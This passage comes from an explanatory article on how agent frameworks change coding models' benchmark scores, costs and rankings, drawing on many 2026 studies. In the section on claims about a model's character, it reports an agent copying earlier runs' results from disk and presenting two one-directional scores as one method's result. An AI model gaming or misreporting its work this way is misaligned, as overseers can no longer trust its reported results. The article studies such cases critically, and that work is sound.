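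The study took Goose's figure from a different kind of record than the other two frameworks' figures, and Goose's figure probably leaves out most of the text that the framework sends repeatedly. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands, which both include repeated text, differed by a factor of only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

Arjmandi made the opposite mistake in an earlier version of his study. Some frameworks include reused text in their count of input tokens, and others list it separately. The deepagents count already included it, but Arjmandi's software added it again, so a run with 1,000 input tokens could appear as 1,950. In the earlier version, deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's framework when both ran Opus, and 1.8 times as much as Codex when both ran GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is still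 uncertain because usage data is missing for 58 runs.

Liu and Han calculated costs from separate counts of new input, reused input and output. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive framework cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

One reason for such differences is the fixed text in every request, which takes up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode. But the number of steps can matter more. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was slightly more expensive than Claude Code despite its short prompt, because it took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104.

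Other studies also found larger effects on cost than on success. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a basic shell-only framework was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks, but costs differed significantly. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the minimal framework pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every framework.

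The range is much wider in *Pairing Matters* (2026), where switching frameworks changed the same model's tokens per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18. Qwen3-Coder, for example, used 4.8 million tokens per solved task in AutoCodeRover and 87.8 million in SWE-agent. This measure also rises when an agent solves fewer tasks, so it reflects both token use and success rate.

Resource use can also grow over time within a single framework. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks with one fixed model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls, but the solve rate did not improve by a statistically significant amount. Fifty tasks may be too few to detect a small improvement, but a large and steady one should have appeared over 35 releases. The newer features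 may also help with work that SWE-bench doesn't test.

Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The model solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in each of three runs with the current release, at 44% of the current release's cost. The old release doesn't turn on extended reasoning by default, and the model wrote about a quarter as much text.

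## Whether training ties a model to one framework

A framework suits some models better than others, possibly because those models were trained in it. Developers train coding models on trajectories, each produced in some framework, so a model may learn that framework's conventions along with how to fix bugs.

### Learning the tools along with the skill

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the text of recorded runs, usually from a stronger model. In *Orchard* (2026), for example, the model learns to predict the reasoning and tool calls in each run but not the tools' outputs. A tool call that repairs a bug contains the repair, the tool's name and the format of its arguments, and the model learns all of these together. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself within a framework, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions from attempts that succeeded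 there.

Suppose a model has trained only in the second framework from the web shop example, whose edit tool replaces a range of lines and displays the result. It has learned to fix the shipping bug with a call like this:

```
edit(file="pricing.py", start=12, end=12, text="    if total >= 50:")
```

If the model then runs in a framework that offers only a shell, it may still find the faulty line but request the edit tool it used in training. Depending on the framework, it gets an error message or the run ends. Even if it switches to `sed`, it may not check the result, because every edit in training displayed the new code. It may then submit its work without noticing that `sed` also changed the gift-card rule.

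Large models make such mistakes too. When the *Orchard* researchers collected runs from Qwen3.5-397B, it occasionally called tools that OpenHands doesn't have.

A small test in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) shows that coding skill and familiarity with a framework can differ greatly in the same model. The task was to write a missing method in Django, either directly or within ten steps in SWE-agent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.9 when it wrote the method directly and 0.0 in SWE-agent. A version fine-tuned for SWE-agent scored 24.5 there, but only 5.9 when it wrote the method directly. Fine-tuning also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's SWE-agent score, from 8.6 to 39.6, but didn't lower its direct score (64.1 before and 66.6 after).

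### Models trained on OpenHands trajectories

Many open datasets of trajectories come from OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, a paper for the Automated Software Engineering conference (ASE), tested what happens when models trained on such data run elsewhere. They wrote a program that translates between a framework and any model, which allowed them to run open models in Claude Code. These are the solve rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the two base models (the models before this training) in italics:

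| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| *Qwen3-30B-A3B* | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on OpenHands trajectories. In other frameworks, SWE-Lego scored 8.4 to 44.2 points lower and Nebius 3.7 to 29.3 points lower. The other two models were trained differently. Nex-N1's training data included trajectories in several formats, yet the model also did badly in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

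SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode mainly because it formatted its tool calls in a way OpenCode couldn't read. Most runs contained no usable action, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model could have fixed the bugs.

The base models' scores vary less between frameworks in percentage points, and Thangarajah and colleagues conclude from this that training causes the differences. But the base models' scores were also lower to begin with. Qwen3-32B, a base model, scores 72% lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, a larger relative drop than for any of the three models built on it (29% to 69%). The Nebius model fits the conclusion better, because its score drops by 59%, compared with 44% for its base model.

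Training on OpenHands trajectories carried over to mini-SWE-agent well for SWE-Lego but poorly for Nebius. SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points over its base model in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, while Nebius gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The trained model still beat its base in 15 of the 16 combinations in the table, so "degrade" mostly means that it improved less.

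Part of the apparent loss may also come from differences in testing conditions. The OpenHands scores of the four trained models are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other frameworks themselves. SERA's published score, for instance, was measured with a larger context window than the one used in its training.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows that training on more trajectories from one framework kept improving results in that framework, but the gains transferred only weakly to others. Training on OpenHands trajectories transferred poorly to SWE-agent, while transfer in the other direction was moderately good.

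### The remedy they tested

Thangarajah and colleagues suspected that the models had learned their framework's way of planning, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. As a remedy, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code runs by another model, GLM-4.7. In each run, GLM-4.7 wrote a plan and then carried it out. They tested the result with and without a request to plan first:

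| Framework | Before, no plan | After, no plan | Before, with plan | After, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 52.8% | 48.2% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | 37.2% | 42.4% |

The training improved the model in every framework even though the dataset was small, but the gains in OpenCode are small enough to be noise. The model improved most in the framework that supplied the trajectories. Without a plan, the gap between the best and worst framework grew from 10.6 to 13.6 points, so the training did not make the model less dependent on the framework.

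The evidence that planning is the cause is also indirect. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan, the untrained Qwen model's solve rate in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet could first explore the project for up to 500 steps, and a good plan may already name the faulty function. Help from a stronger model would probably raise the score even if planning habits had nothing to do with the losses. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that the frameworks also differ in tool formats and context handling, which they didn't test separately.

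### Training on several frameworks

Many developers now try to prevent the problem by training on a mix of frameworks. The Qwen team generated its training runs in six frameworks. Upstage, a South Korean company, used OpenHands, Claude Code, OpenCode, KiloCode and Hermes for its Solar Open 2 model. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that a model trained on a single framework overfits to that framework's tool definitions and interaction rules. This rationale doesn't show how much the mixture helped.

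*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) went further and varied the frameworks themselves. It randomised tool names, arguments, output formats and prompts, but kept the tools' functions the same. In the web shop example, the edit tool might be called `edit` in one run and `replace_lines` in the next, so the model would have to read the tool list instead of relying on memory. The training also included broken dependencies and cut-off outputs so that the model could practise recovering from them. The main evaluation ran everything in Claude Code, so it can't show whether the model copes better with unfamiliar frameworks.

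*OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes a more direct comparison between two copies of a Qwen model trained on the same tasks with the same method, one in ZeroClaw alone and the other in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex. The first copy improved by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, even though it hadn't trained in either. The second improved by 9.5 and 20.3 points in those frameworks, and also did better than the first in ZeroClaw. Training in one framework can therefore help in others, but the gains were much larger when the model trained in those frameworks too. Since the second copy trained in all three, the comparison doesn't show how it would do in a framework it hadn't trained in.

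Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on attempts from Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then tested it in those four frameworks and in a minimal one they had left out of training.

They also compared two ways of scoring the attempts. This kind of reinforcement learning gives each attempt an "advantage", calculated from its reward r and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a group of attempts at the same task:

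advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose all four attempts in OpenHands succeed, with a reward of 1, and all four in Aider fail, with a reward of 0. If each framework is its own group, every reward equals its group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (A tiny constant added to the standard deviation σ avoids division by zero.) If all eight attempts form one group, the mean μ and σ are both 0.5, so the OpenHands attempts get an advantage of +1 and the Aider attempts get −1. The model can now learn from the rewards, but it may partly learn to behave as if it were in OpenHands.

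Neither method helped much. The average gain in the four training frameworks was 0.48 points with separate groups and 0.77 with pooled groups. In the unseen framework, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, well within noise. Solve rates differed much more between frameworks, averaging 2.1% in Aider and 9.3% in OpenHands. Training also barely changed how often the model searched, edited or tested, while switching frameworks changed this substantially. Because the model was so weak and there were only 183 training tasks, the experiment mainly shows that mixing frameworks doesn't guarantee a model that works equally well in all of them.

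### One DeepSeek model in eight configurations

DeepSeek ran the most extensive test of a single strong model, described in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It kept the model's weights, the tasks and the reasoning effort the same across eight configurations from six framework families. It ran each task in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, eight times and each Terminal-Bench task three times.

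| Framework | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The scores span 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, while four versions of Claude Code differed by at most 1.4 points on either benchmark. The framework clearly still affects the scores, but none of them collapsed as SWE-Lego's did in OpenCode.

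The developers attribute this robustness to varied training data. That is plausible, because the model's reinforcement learning included several versions of Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and all three modes of DeepSeek's own framework. But those make up six of the eight configurations, so the test mostly covers frameworks the model was trained on. The report doesn't list the other two, Codex and mini-SWE-agent, among the training frameworks. Codex came near the bottom and mini-SWE-agent near the top, but mini-SWE-agent resembles DeepSeek's Minimal mode, which also offers only a bash tool.

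Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking well either. OpenCode was part of the training but came last on DeepSWE. The two bash-only configurations came first and second on both benchmarks, so a simple interface may suit this model better than a familiar but more complicated one.

A developer's test of its own model can show that one set of weights works in a range of frameworks, but showing that mixed training is the reason would also require training a comparable version in a single framework. The developer also chooses which frameworks to include and has an incentive to fix faulty connections. Here, the developers adapted the tool definitions for Codex and gave Pi an extra search tool. They ran all eight configurations only at maximum effort. In a separate test of three of the configurations on DeepSWE, the Minimal mode was the weakest at low effort and improved the most as effort rose.

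Liu and Han tested this model independently and also found only small differences between frameworks overall. However, the frameworks ranked in a different order, as OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent on their hardest tasks.

### Whether a company's own framework suits its models best

Companies can fit a model to their own product by training it in that product's framework. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in the same framework that customers use, with the same tools and message format. Each change to the product then becomes part of later training. Laguna's fine-tuning data also included runs from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Outside developers also seem to expect models to be accustomed to their maker's tools, since OpenCode gives GPT models a patch tool copied from Codex.

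METR and Arjmandi found no clear benefit from running a model in its developer's own framework, while Ramp's results suggest a benefit for some GPT models but not for Claude.

Even a clear advantage wouldn't show that training caused it. A well-designed framework should help models from any company, whereas training should help mainly the models that practised in it. To tell these apart, researchers can run an outside model in the same two frameworks and compare the gaps:

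home advantage = (own model's gap between frameworks) − (outside model's gap)

The results from Zheng and colleagues allow this calculation for DeepSeek Harness. It scored below Hermes, the best framework in their study, by 5.2 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4.0 with GLM 5.1 and 6.0 with Qwen 3.6-flash. The average gap for the two non-DeepSeek models is 5.0 points, so DeepSeek's home advantage is −5.2 − (−5.0) = −0.2 points, which is practically zero. DeepSeek Harness came fourth of seven with every model, so its lower scores seem to come from its design.

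DeepSeek trained its model in so many frameworks that any advantage in its own may be unusually hard to find. A model tested in another company's framework may also have been trained in it, as DeepSeek's was in Claude Code.

Training the same model in a fixed framework gives more direct evidence, because changes to the framework's design can't explain the results. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three frameworks. On SWE-bench Verified, its solve rate rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The gap between OpenHands and OpenCode shrank from 6.8 to 3.8 points, so training may have removed nearly half of OpenCode's disadvantage, though a three-point change could also be noise.

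The effects of training and framework design are hardest to separate when the two develop together. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a second model kept revising the framework's tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at certain points) while the coding model trained. Removing these additions afterwards, with the coding model unchanged, lowered its solve rate by up to 7.7 points. The drop may have occurred because the model had learned to rely on the additions, because they would help any model, or both. Giving them to a model that had never trained with them would show how much they help without such training.

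## How comparisons across frameworks mislead

A benchmark score measures a model running in a particular framework, though people usually quote it as a fact about the model alone. If two models ran in different frameworks, the gap between their scores includes the effect of the frameworks, and readers can't tell from the two scores alone how large that effect is.

### The parts of a score

Each score in a comparison can be written as a sum:

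score = overall average + model effect + framework effect + interaction + noise

The overall average covers all the configurations in the comparison. The model effect is how far a model's average across the frameworks lies above or below the overall average, and the framework effect is how far a framework's average across the models does. The interaction is how much better or worse one model does in one framework than we would expect from these averages. Noise is whatever would change if someone repeated the runs or drew a new set of similar tasks.

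*MedicalHarness* (2026) splits scores on medical tasks in much the same way. It ran each framework as released, so its framework effect includes differences in output limits and retry rules as well as in prompts and tools. The effect might have been smaller if every framework had had the same output limit. The size of a "framework effect" therefore depends on what the researchers let vary.

CLI-Tool-Bench, in which agents recreate command-line programs from scratch, has the data for a worked example because all seven models ran in the same two frameworks. A test counts as a semantic match if the agent's program runs without an error, makes the same file changes as the original and prints output with the same meaning. GPT-5.4 judged the meaning, although it was also one of the contestants. (Its judgements closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 pairs of outputs.) Hu, Wang and colleagues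 report these average scores:

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-k2.5 | 36.41 | 51.16 | +14.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 30.11 | 39.07 | +8.96 |
| GLM-5 | 28.54 | 33.23 | +4.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.88 | 31.82 | +2.94 |
| Qwen-3.5-plus | 28.86 | 30.75 | +1.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.44 | 27.41 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.21 | 14.02 | +6.81 |

The scores date from early 2026, so they don't show what current models can do.

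MiniMax outscores GPT-5.4 in both frameworks, by 1.23 points in OpenHands and 7.25 in mini-SWE-agent. But GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent (31.82) outscores MiniMax in OpenHands (30.11), so someone who saw only those two scores would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 does better.

The average of the four scores is 32.47. MiniMax averages 34.59 and GPT-5.4 averages 30.35, so their model effects are +2.12 and −2.12. The framework effects are +2.975 for mini-SWE-agent and −2.975 for OpenHands. For MiniMax in mini-SWE-agent, these add up to 37.565. The actual score is 1.505 higher, which is the interaction:

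39.07 = 32.47 + 2.12 + 2.975 + 1.505

The interaction is +1.505 for MiniMax in mini-SWE-agent and for GPT-5.4 in OpenHands, and −1.505 for the other two configurations. This means that switching from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent raised MiniMax's score by 6.02 points more than it raised GPT-5.4's.

On average, the models are 4.24 points apart and the frameworks are 5.95 points apart, so comparing models across frameworks can mislead. When the weaker model has the better framework, it appears to lead by 5.95 − 4.24 = 1.71 points. When the stronger model has the better framework, it appears to lead by 5.95 + 4.24 = 10.19 points, which is more than its lead when both models use the same framework.

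In 19 of the 21 pairs of models in the table, the same model wins in both frameworks. In five of those 19 pairs, the losing model would beat the other if it ran in mini-SWE-agent and the other ran in OpenHands.

This arithmetic ignores the uncertainty in the scores. Each score rests on 94 attempts, one per program, so its standard error can be as large as 5 points. Hu, Wang and colleagues found the ranking of the top models statistically significant and point to the tens of thousands of tests behind the scores, but all the tests of a program depend on the same attempt to write it. The 6-point difference between MiniMax's and GPT-5.4's gains could be noise. The evidence for the framework effect is stronger, since six of the seven models scored higher in mini-SWE-agent and the seventh tied.

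### What leaderboards show

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, checked how often earlier work had compared models under equal conditions. They looked at nine benchmarks for coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They found that earlier work had run at least four of the models on their list in the same framework on only two of the nine. They then ran nine models on all nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs.

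One of the benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified Mini, a selection of 50 tasks. The leaderboard has results on it from SWE-agent and from HAL Generalist, a framework for many kinds of work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite these scores from it:

| Model | SWE-agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |

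They also cite a gap of nearly 48 points for OpenAI's o4-mini. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't one of the nine models in the leaderboard's paper, so its scores presumably come from a later update of the website.)

Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 22 points in both frameworks, so the interaction between model and framework is zero here. But GPT-5 in SWE-agent scores 12 points higher than Sonnet in HAL Generalist. Comparing models across different frameworks can therefore make the weaker model look better, even when both models respond to the framework in the same way, if the gap between the frameworks is larger than the gap between the models.

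Noise can't explain a 34-point gap on 50 tasks. But SWE-agent is built for coding and HAL Generalist isn't, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the choice between two good coding frameworks matters. For such pairs, Liu and Han could often rule out differences of more than 2 to 5 points. The research group Epoch AI found intermediate differences. According to Zhang and colleagues, its December 2025 analysis of SWE-bench Verified reported that changing only the framework moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These are the largest gaps, so typical ones are smaller.

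In a May 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that leaderboards routinely credit models with gains that come from frameworks. They point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, a sign of progress in the field, or a property of the whole agent, but only the last reading is correct without further evidence.

Higher scores can be mistaken for model progress when frameworks improve along with models. Zhang and colleagues cite LangChain, an agent software company, which raised one model's Terminal-Bench 2.0 score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt and adding checks and other software around the model. If LangChain had switched to a newer model at the same time, readers might have credited the new model with all 13.7 points.

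### A grid built to test the claim

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim too, that among frontier models of similar strength, the framework often affects scores on long tasks more than the model does. To test it, they ran three models in three versions of a framework on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal version kept the full history and never retried a failed tool. The improved version compressed the history, offered fewer tools and gave clearer error messages. The full version also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. These are the average solve rates over two runs:

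| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The full version's solve rate was 10 points higher than the minimal one's on average, while the models' averages were less than 2 points apart. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between frameworks was 7.8 times the variance between models.

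That ratio mostly reflects how they set up the test. They picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4) and designed three frameworks to be different. If they had picked one strong and two weak models and three similar frameworks, the choice of model would have mattered more than the framework. They acknowledge that the ratio isn't universal, and that it's hard to say which models are "comparable" because the leaderboard used to judge this also mixes frameworks.

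In six of the paper's nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the framework changed. But three of those swaps depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. In the first run alone, those leads were ties, which leaves only three swaps. The two runs of each configuration never differed by more than one point, but the true noise is probably larger. If about 13% of outcomes change on a rerun, as Liu and Han found on their hard tasks, differences of 3 or 4 points should be common. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a better framework changed which model was best, although it is good evidence that the framework helped all three.

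### Separating model and framework statistically

A full grid isn't always available, so some researchers estimate the two effects from whatever scores exist. *How good is your harness?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents a statistical method for attributing the variation in agents' scores to their models and frameworks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best framework raised scores about as much as picking the best model. Some frameworks also worked better with some models than with others.

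*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, which covers many benchmarks, shows what a simple version of such a separation looks like. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits this equation to the score s of configuration i on benchmark j:

s_ij = β₀ + model_i + framework_i + u_j + ε_ij

Here β₀ is a baseline, u_j adjusts for how hard the benchmark is, and ε_ij is whatever the other terms don't explain. The model and framework values are the ones that best fit all the scores. The estimated gap between the best and worst models was 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst frameworks.

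However much data there is, separating the model's effect on scores from the framework's requires a model that ran in both frameworks, or a chain of such overlaps connecting them. Suppose model A scores 60% in framework X and model B scores 70% in framework Y. Model B might be 10 points better, framework Y might be 10 points better, or the gap might come from any combination of the two. If model A also scores 66% in framework Y, then in principle the framework accounts for 6 points and the model for 4. Few of the models in Bulut's leaderboard analysis had run in more than one framework.

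The equation also has no term for the interaction, so it adds the same number of points for every model when the framework changes. Suppose nobody had run MiniMax in mini-SWE-agent on CLI-Tool-Bench. GPT-5.4 gained 2.94 points from the switch, so the equation would predict 30.11 + 2.94 = 33.05 for MiniMax. MiniMax actually scored 39.07. The prediction is 6.02 points too low, which is the same difference between the two models' gains as before.

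To measure the interaction between model and framework, researchers need at least some pairs of models that were both scored in the same two frameworks. They also need repeated runs, or at least the result for every task, because an interaction and a lucky run look the same in a table of averages.

These three studies appear to disagree about whether models or frameworks matter more because they compared different things. The Harbor data included small models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which widens the range between models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded such differences. The ratios are also on different scales. Variance uses squared distances, so a variance ratio of 7.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8 in ordinary points (√7.8), while Harbor's 5.2 is already in points. Each of these numbers would change with a different selection of models and frameworks, so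 none is a general measure of how much frameworks matter.

### When the ranking itself depends on the framework

In the cases so far, one model was better in both frameworks, and the mistake was to compare the models across frameworks. Sometimes neither model is better in both, so there is no overall winner.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it in the three other frameworks that could run either model, by as much as 30 points in Pi. A benchmark that held the framework constant would have put Claude ahead if it used OpenHands and GPT far ahead if it used Pi.

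*When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four frameworks on Terminal-Bench 2, with four attempts at each task. On average across the attempts, DeepSeek did best in DeepAgents, Kimi in Pi, MiniMax in OpenCode, and Qwen in Codex and Pi, which tied. These different winners are by themselves weak evidence that the best framework depends on the model, since chance would usually put different frameworks on top even if all four were equally good. The gap for MiniMax is more convincing evidence, since it scored 18.0 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, DeepSeek's best framework.

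The choice of framework can also matter for only one of the models tested. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, it barely mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode. If the researchers had tested only the first two models, they could reasonably have concluded that the choice of framework was unimportant.

But models often rank in the same order from one framework to another. In Zheng and colleagues' study of seven general-purpose frameworks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.1 by 6.4 to 10.9 points in every framework, and GLM 5.1 always beat Qwen 3.6-flash. Models whose scores are far apart tend to keep their order when they share a framework, but even they can swap places when their frameworks differ. For example, GLM 5.1 in Hermes (73.1%) scored higher than DeepSeek in GenericAgent (71.5%).

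### Claims about a model's character

The same mistake affects claims about how models behave. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, gave agents five machine-learning research problems and asked them to improve on existing methods. They report that Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex did better than Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, which "showed signs of subtle reward hacking". (Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the intended work.)

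They describe two cases in detail. In one, the agent in Claude Code couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders from earlier agents' runs and copied their results. In the other, the agent had to match images with text in both directions. It made one version that scored 79.0% from image to text and another that scored 79.26% from text to image. Each scored only 0.1% in the opposite direction, but the agent reported the two good scores as if they came from a single method.

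Both cases are serious, and the researchers threw out the second result. But Opus 4.5 ran only in Claude Code and GPT-5.2-Codex ran only in Codex, so the data can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the framework. The results don't show that Claude models cheat more than GPT models or that Claude Code is to blame, although the paper presents the comparison as a test of the framework.

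Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agents the same budgets, prompts and web access, which rules out other explanations but not this one. To find out whether the behaviour came from the model or the framework, someone would have to run Opus 4.5 in a second framework and a GPT model in Claude Code, several times each, and count how often it occurred. The behaviour also depended on opportunity, since the agent could copy old results only because it had access to them. The researchers removed that access before their final runs.

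*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) shows that rankings of conduct can also depend on the framework. It tested how well four models followed a bank's rules in five frameworks, with 156 cases in each configuration. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant model when the framework added a reviewer (93.6% of cases correct) and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). That drop is statistically significant, but the exact ranks are less certain because neighbouring models' intervals overlap. The evidence that frameworks affected the four models differently also falls just short of significance (p = 0.07).

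In CLI-Tool-Bench, which model took the fewest steps depended on the framework. In mini-SWE-agent it was GPT-5.4, with 2.3 per task to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 7.2, but in OpenHands it was Sonnet, with 7.5 to GPT-5.4's 12.0. Someone who used only mini-SWE-agent would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 takes the fewest steps in general. There is better evidence that Sonnet tends to stop early, because in both frameworks it took few steps and had the lowest share of programs that could be installed (37% and 52%). Two frameworks aren't many, but a habit that appears in both is more likely to come from the model.

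### One framework for every model

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same framework. The SWE-bench team does this with mini-SWE-agent, and CAIS uses a uniform set-up for its dashboard of SWE-Bench Pro scores. The framework then affects every model equally, so it doesn't distort the comparison.

Even when models share a framework, it may suit one better than another, as OpenHands suited Claude in *Finding the Right Fit*. Testing in a shared framework also doesn't show what a model can do in the product people actually use. The software developer Simon Willison notes that SWE-bench uses one system prompt for all models, which is important for fairness but means that the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of different frameworks and prompts.

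Running every model in the same framework can also mislead if the benchmark's limits are too tight for that framework. *Benchmarks as Software* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, switching from Codex to Terminus 2 with the same OpenAI model lowered the score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could evidently do the work in Terminus 2 but had run out of time. A leaderboard that ran every model in Terminus 2 under the original limits would have made this one look much less capable.

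These objections limit what the results mean, but the results are still useful. A ranking in mini-SWE-agent shows which model does best in that framework, which is close enough for many purposes. Testers can reduce the remaining risk by repeating the comparison in a second, very different framework and checking whether higher limits change the ranking.

### Each model in its own company's framework

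To show each model at its best, testers can also run it in the framework its developer built for it, but models often score higher in a different one. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was Claude's best framework on two of three benchmarks but trailed OpenHands on the third. Codex was never GPT's best framework. Many open models also have no framework of their own, so testers have to choose one for them.

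The bigger problem is that no two models in this design share a framework, so the model's effect can't be separated from the framework's. But for a customer choosing between subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex, comparing the complete products is right, and improvements to the framework are as real as improvements to the model. The results mislead only when someone publishes them under the models' names.

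### A full grid

Running every model in every framework shows which model works best in each framework, which framework works best for each model, and how much the best choice of one depends on the other.

A useful grid of models and frameworks can be small, though cost is the usual objection to running one. Ten models in six frameworks make 60 configurations before any reruns, but Zhang and colleagues propose two models in two frameworks as the minimum. Their own grid of 1,800 attempts cost $216, or about 12 cents per attempt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. At these prices, a two-by-two grid with 500 tasks and three runs of each configuration would cost between about $720 and $11,000.

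A grid also includes pairings that nobody uses, and a faulty connection between a model and an unfamiliar framework can look like an interaction between the two. Kapoor and colleagues ran into several such problems. Many agents had settings written for specific models. GPT-5's reasoning didn't work at first in the software they used to connect models to frameworks, and when OpenAI removed one option from its interface, several frameworks stopped working with its newer models. It is therefore sensible to read some trajectories from every configuration before interpreting its score, especially if the score is low.

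Finally, a model's average score in a grid depends on which frameworks the grid includes. Adding three frameworks that suit Claude would raise Claude's average without any change to the model. The individual scores are more useful than the averages, because a team that works in OpenCode needs to know how models perform in OpenCode.

To support a claim about models, the best method is to run each model in each of a few frameworks, if the testers have the resources. Running all the models in one shared framework is an acceptable substitute when their performance is far apart. Running each model in its own framework supports only claims about products.

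### What a report needs to state

Some benchmarks already enforce part of this. Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard requires five attempts per task and doesn't let teams change the time or memory limits, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Zhang and colleagues propose a longer disclosure card with seven headings, from the tools and memory rules to the permissions. Based on the problems found in practice, readers need at least the following:

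- **The claim.** Is the comparison about models, frameworks or complete products?
- **The exact model,** including its version, reasoning effort, provider and any helper models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model behind the same name without notice, and that some resellers could serve differently compressed versions of it.
- **The exact framework,** including its version, system prompt, tools, context management and every setting that differs from the default.
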